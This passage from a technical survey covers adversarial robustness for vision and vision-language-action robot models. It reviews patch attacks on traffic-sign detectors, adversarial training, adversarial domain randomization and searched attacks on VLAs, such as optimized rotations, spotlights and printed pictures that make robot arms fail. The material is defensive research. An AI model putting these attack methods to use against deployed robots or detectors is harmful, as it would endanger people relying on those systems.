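| Random colours, random position | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| Optimized colours, fixed position | 85.1% | 93.9% |
| Optimized colours, random position | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Optimized colours, optimized position | 45.1% | 10.6% |

Training with random patches gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10 and only a little on traffic signs. Training with optimized patches in one corner did worse than random patches on traffic signs, because the attacker could put the patch somewhere else. None of these gains reduced accuracy on clean images, since the model in the last row misclassified 8.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and the ordinary model 9.7%.

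However, the position search isn't always worth its computation. In another comparison, Rao and colleagues gave every method the same 50 forward passes per image. On CIFAR-10, patches in random positions gave a lower error (35.7%) than the full position search (56.5%), because all 50 passes could be used to optimise the colours. On GTSRB, a search that saved computation by trying one random direction at a time did best.

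Some robots find objects with a separate detector network, which must locate every object in an image as well as name it. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) built the *REAP* benchmark from 14,651 real traffic signs in street photographs. Their software tilts each adversarial patch to match the sign and adjusts its brightness to the light in the photograph. As a baseline defence, they trained three detectors on randomly placed patches generated by a five-step PGD search. The attacker had full access to each defended detector and optimized one patch for each type of sign.

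With two 10-by-20-inch patches on each sign, the Faster R-CNN detector missed 50% of the signs after ordinary training and 13.9% after adversarial training. Adversarial training helped YOLOF much less, reducing its miss rate from 72.8% to 57.7%. DINO's miss rate fell from 62.8% to 3.6%.

The DINO result is suspiciously good, because the trained version missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% with a small one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to certain patches. It may have learned that a patch usually means there is a sign, since the training patches were made for signs. In further attacks with a separate patch for each sign, they fooled the trained DINO on only 2.7% of the signs it could otherwise detect. They still wrote that "further research is needed before we can have full confidence".

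Realistic rendering also weakened the attacks. In a version with 11 sign types, small patches fooled the ordinary Faster R-CNN on 73% of the synthetic signs it could otherwise detect, but on only 39% of the real ones when the patches were rendered to match the signs' light and angle. Matching the light made more difference than matching the angle. Tests that paste a patch flat onto an image may therefore overestimate the danger.

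*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a single training method meant to protect against both adversarial patches and clothing printed with an adversarial pattern, which covers much more of a person. The method puts a patch at a random place on an object, divides the patch into 64 squares, and uses a single gradient computation to select the half that affect the loss most. It then adds a perturbation of at most 4 levels out of 255 to the whole image.

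The detector was a Faster R-CNN trained on about 118,000 photographs of everyday objects and tested on finding people. Every attack was designed with full access to the defended detector. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

| Training | No attack | Patch | Printed clothing | Camouflage clothing |
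|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint whole-image perturbations | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on faint changes to the whole image also helped against patches here, unlike in most of Wu and colleagues' tests, so the protection can partly carry over. Ten other defences, mostly filters meant to remove or ignore a patch, scored 6 or less against either kind of clothing.

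When Li and colleagues trained on square patches alone, without the faint perturbation, the detector scored 35.4 against patches, slightly below the ordinary detector, and its scores against clothing were under 2. Patch-only training worked well for Rao and colleagues, probably in part because they tested on the same size and kind of patch as in training. In PBCAT, a training patch could change a colour value by at most 64 levels, whereas the printed patches in the test had no such limit. Li and colleagues also found that making the training patches much larger lowered the scores, perhaps because a large patch destroys most of the information about the object.

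PBCAT's results also varied by detector. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, it raised the score against camouflage clothing from 2.8 to 56.8, but raised the score against the other printed clothing only from 0.3 to 16.8.

### Protection follows the training perturbations

As in the lighting example, worst-case training covers only the perturbation set, and a network can fail just outside it. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply once the attack slightly exceeded the limit used in training. A VLA whose image encoder has trained on patches can likewise fail on patches unlike those it trained on.

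*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of training attacks for detectors, covers faint and moderate whole-image perturbations but not patches. Winter, Martini and colleagues fine-tuned two detectors on training photographs altered with several published attacks. One attack, OSFD, distorts the detector's internal features, so that objects disappear or false ones appear. Another, EBAD, mainly makes the detector mislabel objects. The table shows YOLOv3's average precision with the strongest EBAD setting.

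| Fine-tuned on | No attack | OSFD | EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Training on each attack protected best against that attack, and training on the mixture came close to the better score in both columns. Mixing attacks that cause different kinds of error therefore makes sense. But Winter and colleagues generated the training images in advance, so their method does the outer update without a new inner search. They don't report re-optimizing the attacks against the fine-tuned detectors, so the scores measure resistance to known attacks, and an adaptive attacker might do considerably better.

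Training on one attack can make a model worse against another. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a stop-sign detector on 416 images with optimized stickers. Under a simple one-step whole-image attack, its average precision was 40.8%, compared with 72.7% without this training. Under random noise, it was 55.1%, compared with 70.5%. This test also used attack images made in advance.

### When the inner search is weak

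Adversarial training produces a robust network only if its search finds strong perturbations. The fastest search takes one large gradient step, but Mądry and colleagues found that training with it can fail completely when the perturbation limit is larger. The network learned to handle the narrow range of images that one step produces, but it had no robustness against projected gradient descent (PGD). Training against PGD avoids this failure but takes more computation, because each inner step needs a forward and backward pass.

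Testing with a weak search is just as misleading. Rao and colleagues attacked one of their patch-trained CIFAR-10 models with increasing numbers of search steps, using three random starts each time. The model misclassified 16.4% of the images at 10 steps, 18.1% at 100 and 57.2% at 1,000. Someone who stopped at 100 steps would have seen the error level off and concluded that the defence held.

Comparing attacks can expose a weak search, because a stronger attack should do more damage. In Chen and colleagues' stop-sign test, a many-step version of PGD barely harmed the undefended detector, leaving its average precision at 95.1%, while the one-step attack cut it to 72.7%. The team attributes this to the simple task, with only one kind of object to detect, but the many-step search may also have been badly tuned.

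The REAP results contain a milder sign of the same problem. Small patches optimized on the defended Faster R-CNN fooled it on 5.1% of the signs it could otherwise detect, while patches optimized on a different defended detector fooled it on 7.0%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without, so the first search probably missed some of the worst patches. When Hingun and colleagues optimized a separate patch for each sign, the figure rose to 16%.

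## Adversarial domain randomization as a search for hard scenes

Adversarial domain randomization uses the same simulator, scene parameters and exact labels as domain randomization, but it searches for hard scenes instead of drawing scenes at random from a fixed distribution. The search tries different lamp positions, object poses or camera angles, measures where the model does badly, and generates more scenes of that kind. If a robot fails only under a combination that comes up once in a thousand random draws, the search can find that combination and put it in every fifth training image.

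### The hardest distribution of scenes

With $s$ for the arrangement of objects, $\xi$ for the scene parameters and $g$ for the renderer, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[L\big(f_\theta(g(s,\xi)),\,y(s)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions the search can choose from. The search looks for the distribution $p$ with the highest average loss for the current model, and training then lowers the model's loss under $p$.

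| Method | What varies | How training picks the change | What training minimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Scene parameters | Random draws from fixed ranges | Average loss |
| Adversarial domain randomization | Scene parameters | Draws from a distribution that shifts toward high loss | Average loss under the hardest distribution |
| Adversarial training | Usually pixels | A separate search for each image | Worst loss for each image, averaged over images |

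An average can't exceed its largest term, so if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution, the hardest one puts all its probability on the worst setting. In the lighting example, the search would train model A only on low sun. Practical methods avoid this by shifting the distribution a little at a time, keeping it spread out, or controlling only some of the parameters and drawing the rest at random.

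Even if the search reached the worst setting, it would differ from PGD on pixels. Moving lamps and turning objects can't produce arbitrary colour patterns, and the search chooses one distribution for all images, whereas PGD finds a separate perturbation for each.

PGD also requires the gradient of the loss with respect to each parameter, which most simulators don't compute. The searches therefore use trial and error, rendering a scene, running the model and recording the result. The simplest searches choose from a short list, as in *RobustVLA* (2025), where a bandit algorithm trains the model more on the image corruptions that harm it most.

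### A policy that proposes scenes

Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani (2018) built an early version of adversarial domain randomization for image models in *VADRA*. They pointed out that sampling the parameters uniformly does not cover the possible images uniformly. A simulator may render the same car many times in slightly different light, and a detector learns little from the repeats.

VADRA has two parts. The learner is an ordinary vision model, such as a car detector. The policy is a set of probabilities over scene parameters. One round goes like this:

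1. The policy draws a batch of scene parameters, and the simulator renders the images with their labels.
2. The learner trains on them.
3. The policy draws a second batch, and the simulator renders that too.
4. The program measures the learner's error on each image in the second batch, without training on it.
5. The policy's probabilities shift toward the settings that produced large errors.

The policy's reward for a scene is thus the size of the learner's error on it. (The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign, which would reward easy scenes and contradicts the paper's own objective. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) describes a later version of the method as rewarding the policy with the learner's loss.)

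Step 5 uses a standard rule from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE:

$$\omega\leftarrow\omega+\frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(r_i-b)\,\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(\xi_i)$$

Here $\omega$ denotes the policy's parameters, $M$ is the number of scenes in the second batch, $r_i$ is the reward for scene $i$, and $b$ is a baseline computed from earlier rewards. The update makes a setting more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. The rule uses only the rewards, so the renderer can be a black box.

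Khirodkar and colleagues first tested adversarial domain randomization on a toy task with CLEVR, a generator of images of simple shapes. The learner had to name an object's colour. The policy assigned a probability to each of the 252 combinations of shape, material, colour and size. Training on only the smallest objects gave perfect accuracy on the test images, but training on only the largest did not. The policy soon concentrated on small objects, and the learner did better than one trained on uniform random draws.

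The gain was small on Syn2Real, where a model learns 12 kinds of object from rendered images and then has to recognize them in photographs. The policy controlled only which kind of object to render. Average accuracy rose from 25.5% with domain randomization to 27.1%, or from 47.6% to 50.5% when the model could also adapt using some unlabelled photographs. Without those photographs, accuracy rose from 3% to 12% on bicycles, 3% to 10% on trucks and 10% to 18% on knives, but fell from 48% to 40% on aeroplanes and 55% to 48% on trains, as one would expect from a goal that gives more weight to the hardest cases. The lowest class accuracy rose from 3% to 9%, although a random guess would be right about 8% of the time.

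The third test was car detection in VIRAT, a collection of surveillance footage. The policy divided the ground into cells and decided where to put cars, people and distractors, while the simulator drew textures, sizes and poses at random. The table shows average precision on 5,000 real images from each of two scenes.

| Training images per scene | Scene selection | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
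| 5,000 | Random | 96.5 | 88.1 |
| 5,000 | Searched | 97.6 | 94.7 |
| 10,000 | Random | 98.9 | 97.6 |
| 10,000 | Searched | 98.2 | 96.4 |

With 5,000 images, the search helped a lot on scene 2, where the edge of the picture cuts off many cars. With 10,000, plain randomization was slightly better on both scenes. Khirodkar and colleagues explain that, with about ten objects per image, random draws had by then produced enough useful examples. The search may also have left the detector with fewer ordinary views. In this test, the search reduced the number of images needed for a good score but didn't raise the best score.

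All three tests measured average performance on a fixed set of images. Testing whether the method improves the worst case would require searching for the scenes that the trained model handles worst. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* makes this criticism of the later version, and its own evaluation searches for the worst case in the same parameter space that it uses for training.

### Scenes that no model can learn from

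A search rewarded only for the learner's error can succeed by making the scene impossible to interpret. If it switches off every lamp, the image is black and the loss is high whatever the model's weights are, so the search keeps choosing dark scenes. The learner gains nothing from the black images and trains on fewer lit ones.

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, encountered this problem with a simulated moon lander. Their method randomizes physical properties, such as engine strength or friction, instead of appearance, but the search is similar. The agent attempts the task in a proposed setting and in an ordinary reference setting. A second network, the discriminator, predicts from the agent's movements which setting it was in. The search receives a high reward when the discriminator identifies the proposed setting, so it favours settings where the agent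 behaves differently from how it behaves in the reference setting. Several samplers run in parallel, and a term in their update keeps their proposals different from one another.

In one experiment the engine strength ranged from 8 to 20, with a normal value of 13, and weaker engines made landing harder. The samplers drew engine strengths roughly evenly for the first 650,000 training steps, then concentrated on strong engines, which the agent handled poorly. By 800,000 steps the agent could land with strong engines, and the samplers moved to weak ones. The final agent performed similarly to one trained only on a hand-picked hard range. An agent trained on uniform draws still failed with the weakest engines.

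An earlier run had used a range from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the lander almost always hits the ground too fast, whatever the agent does. The samplers concentrated on those values, and the agent learned a useless policy. Raising the lower limit solved the problem. Mehta and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the values the samplers concentrated on showed which range was wrong before anyone tested a real robot.

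Their reward is an imperfect measure of failure, though, because a good agent should push a slippery puck differently from a sticky one, and the discriminator can detect that difference even when the agent succeeds. Muratore and colleagues classify the method as "adaptive" rather than "adversarial" domain randomization in their review. On real robot arms, policies trained with this method did as well as or better than those trained with uniform randomization, and their results varied less between training runs.

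Setting the limits by hand is harder with many parameters, because impossible scenes may come from combinations of values. A low lamp and a tall box may each be harmless but together put the bowl in complete shadow.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) changes the reward instead. Its method trains two agents on the same proposed scenes and rewards the search for the difference in their scores, which approximates the first agent's regret:

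$$\text{regret}\approx U(\text{second agent})-U(\text{first agent})$$

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. Both agents score 0 in an impossible scene and 1 in an easy one, so the search's reward is 0 in either case. If the second agent scores 0.8 and the first 0.2, the reward is 0.6. The reward is therefore highest for scenes that are difficult but solvable.

Searching for scenes with high regret can also fail, because some regret may be impossible to remove, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Suppose a bowl sits under one of two identical cloths. An agent that happens to lift the correct cloth first will beat one that doesn't, but an agent can't learn which cloth to choose. Once the search finds such scenes, it proposes only these, and learning stalls even though the agent could still improve on others. Beukman and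 colleagues propose a refined objective that lets the agent keep learning from the remaining scenes.

### Between the average and the worst case

An engineer doesn't have to choose between the plain average and the absolute worst case. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two with a single number $q$:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

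The perturbation $\delta$ comes from a distribution $\mu$. With $q=1$ the formula gives the ordinary average. As $q$ grows, large losses dominate, and in the limit only the largest one counts. Another way to get a goal in between is to average over only the worst fraction of cases, which is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Applied to the two invented models and their ten lighting conditions, with the number of failures as the loss, these goals give:

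| Goal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average ($q=1$) | 10 | 15 |
| $q=2$ | 19.5 | 15.1 |
| $q=10$ | 47.7 | 15.6 |
| Average of the worst two lightings | 33 | 17 |
| Worst lighting | 60 | 18 |

Model A is better only on the plain average. Already at $q=2$, its bad result in low sun outweighs its advantage under the other nine lighting conditions.

For high $q$, random sampling badly underestimates the formula's value, because most of it comes from a few rare perturbations. Rice and colleagues instead use an estimator that starts with ordinary random perturbations and gradually favours those with high loss, sampling in proportion to the loss raised to a power that rises from 0 to $q$. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way. They applied it to CIFAR-10 classifiers, changing each colour value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

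| Training | Average loss | $q=1000$, random sampling | $q=1000$, shifted sampling | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 1.22 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random perturbations | 0.41 | 0.76 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| PGD perturbations | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Training on random perturbations cut the loss under PGD by only about a fifth. Training on PGD perturbations cut it by more than nine tenths but raised the average loss.

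Rice and colleagues also tested a perturbation set with only a few parameters: flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, rescaling by up to 10% and small crops. The ordinary classifier's average loss was 0.45, and the largest loss they found averaged 5.63. Training on random transformations reduced these to 0.19 and 2.02. Random draws seem to cover a handful of parameters far better than thousands of pixels. Lamp positions and camera angles are more like rotations than pixels, so searching over scene parameters probably improves on random training less than PGD does for pixel perturbations, unless the hard scenes are rare.

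Rice and colleagues also trained networks on these objectives. On handwritten digits, a network trained at $q=1000$ with the shifted sampling had a PGD loss of 1.65, compared with 7.36 after training on random perturbations and 0.27 after training on PGD perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the sampling took too much computation to work well, and they leave open how best to do it during training.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets the strength as a tolerated share of failures, $\rho$. With $\rho=0.01$, the model should be right on at least 99% of the random perturbations of an image. During training, the method draws random perturbations of each image, estimates the loss threshold that separates the worst fraction $\rho$ from the rest, and updates the weights using only the losses above it. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where each colour value could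 change by up to 8 levels out of 255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Right on at least 99% of random perturbations | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| PGD perturbations | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Worst fraction of random draws | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Robey and colleagues' method is more accurate than adversarial training on randomly perturbed images and loses almost no accuracy on unaltered ones, but under adversarial attack it is no more accurate than ordinary training.

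The linear detector with about 150,000 colour values, each with a weight of 0.01, shows how both can be true. The worst change of 8 levels per value moves its score by about 47. If every value instead moves 8 levels up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.12. The damaging perturbations are such a tiny share of the possible ones that a 1% tolerance leaves them all out, but an attacker who can choose the perturbation will choose one of these. Ignoring them makes sense for a robot that faces only ordinary variation. Robey and colleagues prove for a simple two-class problem that, with any tolerance above zero, the loss of accuracy shrinks toward zero as the number of pixels grows, whereas with no tolerance it need not shrink.

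In robot control, an engineer can also scale the adversary's effect directly. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) train simulated walking robots against an adversary that adds its own commands to the robot's, scaled by a coefficient that sets its strength. A single adversary didn't reliably make the robots more robust. The researchers explain that if the adversary were a wind that always blew from the north, the robot would learn to lean north and might fall when the wind stopped or came from the south. They therefore train a population of adversaries and pick one at random for each attempt. The resulting robots were about as robust as those trained with domain randomization. Keeping a variety of hard scenes in training matters for scene searches too, because a model trained on one hard lighting condition may learn to handle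 only that condition.

### Searching for scenes that defeat a VLA

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, applied a search over scene parameters to VLAs on the LIBERO tasks. They searched three kinds of change separately:

- **Rotation.** Three angles turn an important object to any orientation, including a cup lying on its side.
- **Light.** Four numbers describe a spot of light: its two coordinates, its radius and its intensity. The brightness falls off smoothly from the centre.
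- **Picture placement.** Two coordinates place an ordinary picture, such as a barcode or a photograph, on the tabletop. The search never alters the picture's pixels.

The search method is the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES), which needs only the model's outputs. It starts with a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters and draws ten settings. The robot attempts the task in each setting, and the program scores each attempt. CMA-ES then moves the centre of the distribution toward the settings with the highest scores, adjusts its width and draws again, for 50 rounds. In an example with invented numbers, the distribution of one angle is centred on 0 degrees and the four most harmful draws are 70, 85, 90 and 110 degrees. The centre moves toward their average, about 89 degrees, and the next ten draws come from around the new centre.

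The score for an attempt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(A^i_{\text{clean}},A^i_{\text{adv}}\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{fail}}$$

The sum compares the robot's action at each step with its action in the unaltered scene. The cosine is 1 if the two actions point the same way and lower if they diverge, so larger deviations raise the score. A robot can take a different route and still finish the task, so the last term adds a large bonus $\lambda$ if the task fails.

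The search maximizes the average score over a distribution of settings, so it has the same form as the inner maximum of adversarial domain randomization. The table shows failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites. In each pair, the left number is for random settings and the right is for searched settings.

| Model | Clean | Rotation | Light | Picture placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% / 83% | 38% / 63% | 33% / 71% |
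| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% / 68% | 26% / 48% | 21% / 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% / 88% | 12.5% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 35% / 86% | 5% / 12% | 12% / 46% |

π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, had the lowest clean failure rate. Random light hardly affected it, and even the worst light the search found made it fail in only 12% of attempts. Picture placement did far more harm. A picture in a random spot raised the failure rate from 4% to 12%, and a picture in a searched spot raised it to 46%, although anyone could print the picture and lay it on a table.

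Random rotation alone raised π0.5's failure rate from 4% to 35%, so much of the damage from rotation doesn't depend on the search. The 86% failure rate under searched rotations may also include tasks that no robot could finish in that pose. Liu and colleagues describe the poses as physically possible, but they report no check in the main text that a capable policy could still complete the task. Unlike a change in lighting, rotation changes the correct movement as well as the image.

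The hard settings occupied a small part of the range. Liu and colleagues widened the distributions they had found for π0.5. On the Spatial suite, making the distribution ten times as wide lowered the failure rate from 98% to 18% under rotation and from 75% to 17% for picture placement. Random settings produced about the same rates (18% and 17%), so random tests would have missed most of the problem.

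All three kinds of change also caused failures on a real arm, though the main text gives no failure rates for it.

### Retraining on the searched scenes

Liu and colleagues then collected examples from the searched settings and trained π0.5 further on them.

| Change to the scene | π0.5 before, random settings | π0.5 before, searched settings | π0.5 after, searched settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 35% | 85.8% | 56.8% |
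| Light | 5% | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Picture placement | 12% | 45.5% | 24.3% |

The failure rate in unaltered scenes rose from 4% to 5%, which could be chance. Failures in searched scenes fell by between a third and a half, a useful gain with little loss of clean performance. But the retrained model fails about twice as often under searched picture placement as the original did under random placement.

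The experiment doesn't show that the search caused the gain, because Liu and colleagues' main text reports no control in which a second copy of π0.5 was trained on the same number of examples from random settings. Random rotations already made the original model fail in about a third of attempts, so random sampling would also have supplied many difficult examples. Training on any rotated objects might have produced much of the improvement. The VIRAT result makes this somewhat more plausible, because there the advantage of searched scenes disappeared once the randomly trained detector had enough images.

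Liu and colleagues also don't say in the main text whether they ran the search again on the retrained model. If they didn't, the lower failure rates may hold only for the old settings.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) includes the missing control by comparing random draws with CMA-ES and Q-DEG, a search for hard scenes that also differ from one another. Each method produced its own training set, which contained only successful attempts. The team tested the original VLA and the three retrained ones on the standard Spatial tasks and on held-out adversarial scenes.

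Q-DEG found more hard but feasible scenes for π0.5 than CMA-ES did, even though CMA-ES optimizes only for failure. Retraining on Q-DEG's scenes reduced performance on the standard tasks less than retraining on scenes from the other two methods, and it substantially improved performance on the adversarial scenes. These results fit the argument from Vinitsky and colleagues' wind example that training needs a variety of hard cases. They also suggest that searching only for the highest failure rate isn't the best way to choose training scenes.

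## Random and worst-case training compared on lighting and camera noise

Two studies of VLAs compare training methods on disturbances other than patches, with differing results. In the first, a model trained on noise found by searching for harmful examples did far better than one trained on random noise, even though the tests used random noise. In the second, training with random colour changes protected a model against a spotlight chosen by search, but the model stopped using colour.

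### How RobustVLA picks the noise

The first study, *RobustVLA* by Guo, Wu and colleagues, starts from π0, the predecessor of π0.5. (Hongyin Zhang and colleagues gave a different method the same name in 2025.) π0 begins with random numbers and turns them into an action in small steps. Its loss measures how far each predicted step departs from the straight path to the recorded action.

RobustVLA keeps this loss and adds two terms:

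$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{in}}+L_{\text{out}}$$

The term $L_{\text{in}}$ is the loss on disturbed inputs, such as a picture with dead pixels, a tilted picture or a reworded instruction, while the recorded action stays the same. For $L_{\text{out}}$, PGD shifts the recorded action by up to 0.03 in the direction that raises the loss most, and the model has to fit the shifted action too. This is meant to prepare the robot for small motor errors.

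Since $L_{\text{in}}$ covers many types of disturbance, the program has to decide which one to train on at each step. Guo and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine but has to try the others now and then to find out which one that is. At training step $n$, the program picks the noise type $i$ with the largest value of

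$$r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}},\qquad r_i=L\big(f_\theta(\omega_i(x)),y\big)-L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

Here $\omega_i(x)$ is the input with noise type $i$ applied, $n_i$ counts how often the program has picked that type, and $\alpha$ is 1. The reward $r_i$ is the extra loss the noise causes. The program normalizes the rewards, so a type with a below-average reward gets a negative value. The square-root term adds a bonus for rarely tried types.

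With invented numbers, the choice after 200 steps might look like this:

| Noise type | Times picked | Payout | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | 100 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 1.03 |
| Rotation | 70 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Image shift | 15 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| Blur | 15 | −0.9 | 0.59 | −0.31 |

The program picks image shift because it has tried it only 15 times, even though dead pixels have done more harm so far. It does not pick blur, which has done too little harm for the bonus to make up the difference.

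After this choice, PGD adds a faint pattern to the disturbed image in three steps of 2 levels each, changing each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels. RobustVLA thus searches the input twice, first over a short list of noise types and then over pixel changes. The first search is close to adversarial domain randomization, and the second is ordinary adversarial training.

The paper's pseudocode updates the bandit with the negative of the loss, which would favour the mildest noise. This contradicts the formula, and the strong results suggest that only the pseudocode is wrong.

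### Success under camera disturbances

Guo and colleagues tested the models on LIBERO under 17 disturbances, of which five affected the robot's actions, six the camera image, three the surroundings and three the instruction. Averaged over all 17, π0 succeeded in 62.6% of attempts, a version trained on randomly chosen input noise in 61.8%, and the full method in 76.6%. On this average, random training showed no benefit over π0.

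The overall average is a poor measure of robust vision, though, because 8 of the 17 disturbances affect the instruction or the robot's actions. Six affect the camera image: Gaussian noise, dead pixels, blur, changed colours, rotation by up to 20 degrees and a shift of up to 15% of the picture. The table gives the average of the paper's results for these six, along with the result of the separate test with changing scene light.

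| Version of π0 | Noise type picked | PGD on image | Action-noise term | Six camera disturbances | Changing light | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | no | no | 62.6% | 94.3% | 62.6% |
| Domain randomization | at random | no | no | 69.9% | 89.0% | 61.8% |
| Action noise only | none | no | yes | 62.0% | 94.6% | 64.8% |
| Full method without the bandit | presumably at random | yes | yes | 75.6% | 92.4% | 69.3% |
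| Full method without action noise | by the bandit | yes | no | 87.0% | 94.3% | 71.7% |
| Full method | by the bandit | yes | yes | 90.0% | 95.6% | 76.6% |

Random training improved camera results by about 7 points, but losses elsewhere, mainly on instructions, cancelled that gain. Average success on instructions fell from 81% to 69%.

The closest match to random training is the full method without action noise, since both disturb only the inputs. The gap is 17 points (69.9% against 87.0%), but the full method without action noise also uses the bandit and adds PGD noise. It may also get more training signal from each example, because it computes a loss on the clean input as well as the disturbed one. Guo and colleagues describe the random version only as π0 trained on randomly selected input perturbations, so it isn't clear whether it kept the clean loss.

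Most of the advantage seems to come from the bandit. Removing it from the full method lowers performance on the camera disturbances by 14 points. Without the bandit, the method is less than 6 points better than plain random training, even though it still has PGD noise and the action-noise term. No version combined the bandit with unperturbed pixels, a test that would have shown what PGD adds.

The bandit helped most with geometric disturbances, raising success from 70.7% to 94.4% under rotation and from 62.3% to 92.7% under image shift. Guo and colleagues think random training overfits to a few easy disturbances. That fits these two rows but not the whole table, because plain random training reached 85.9% under rotation, well above the 70.7% for random choice with PGD noise. Either the PGD noise made rotation harder to learn, or results vary a lot between training runs.

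These tests also draw their disturbances at random. The Gaussian noise, for example, has a standard deviation of 70 levels, far stronger than the PGD pattern, but nobody optimized it against the model. The study therefore shows that adversarial search during training can improve success under random noise, but it doesn't measure the model's worst case.

The lighting test could show little difference between the versions, because the original π0 already succeeded in 94.3% of attempts under changing light and 96.0% without it. The colour test, which changed brightness, saturation and sharpness, was harder. The full method succeeded in 69.5% of attempts, compared with 61.7% for the original and 54.0% for random training.

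The method also worked less evenly on OpenVLA. Average success on the six camera disturbances rose from about 30% to 54%, with gains mostly under Gaussian noise, dead pixels and blur. Under rotation and image shift, it rose by only about 4 percentage points each. Guo and colleagues do not report a randomly trained version of OpenVLA for comparison.

### A searched spotlight against random colour changes

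Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested a much harsher light. Their attacker places a lamp near the robot and chooses its hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and cone angle. The attacker has no access to the model's internals, and the lamp stays the same in every attempt.

To score a setting, the program runs the robot with and without the lamp and compares the paths of the gripper:

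$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\lVert P_t-P'_t\rVert+2\,\lVert P_T-P'_T\rVert+5\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{fail}}$$

$P_t$ is the gripper's position at step $t$ in ordinary light, and $P'_t$ is its position under the lamp. The first term is the average distance between the two paths over $S$ steps, the second gives extra weight to the distance at the end, and the third adds 5 if the task fails. The search runs 300 trials. The first 50 use random settings, and after that the program uses earlier scores to propose settings likely to do more harm.

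The target was SmolVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model built on a vision-language model with about 500 million parameters. One version was trained without image augmentation, and the other was trained on randomly altered images. The alterations could rotate the hue to any other hue, multiply the saturation by 0 to 4 and the brightness by 0.2 to 3, and change contrast and sharpness slightly. This is pixel-level domain randomization with very wide ranges. The table shows success rates over 500 attempts per suite. In the random-light column, each attempt had a new random lamp setting.

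| LIBERO suite | Training images | Ordinary light | Random spotlight | Searched spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Unaltered | 83.0% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Spatial | Random colours | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Object | Unaltered | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Object | Random colours | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Long | Unaltered | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% |
| Long | Random colours | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

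The searched spotlight stopped the ordinary model completely and in one case sent the gripper 115.5 centimetres off its path. A random spotlight already did most of that damage. OpenVLA was nearly as fragile, with success falling from 84.0% to 1.6% on Spatial. (In Eva-VLA, a searched light made π0.5 fail in only 12% of attempts, but that light had no colour setting.)

Random colour changes during training removed almost the whole effect but lowered performance on Long by about 8 points in ordinary light. This training used no search, so random variation can protect a model against a light found by a search.

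Watanabe and colleagues don't report searching for a new spotlight against the retrained model, which makes the result less conclusive. They seem to have reused the old one, because on Spatial and Object the retrained model did slightly better under the searched light than under random ones. The random-light results are therefore the more useful test. The retrained model succeeded about as often under hundreds of random lamps as in ordinary light, so any setting that still makes it fail must be fairly rare, though an attacker might find one.

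### How random colours made the robot ignore colour

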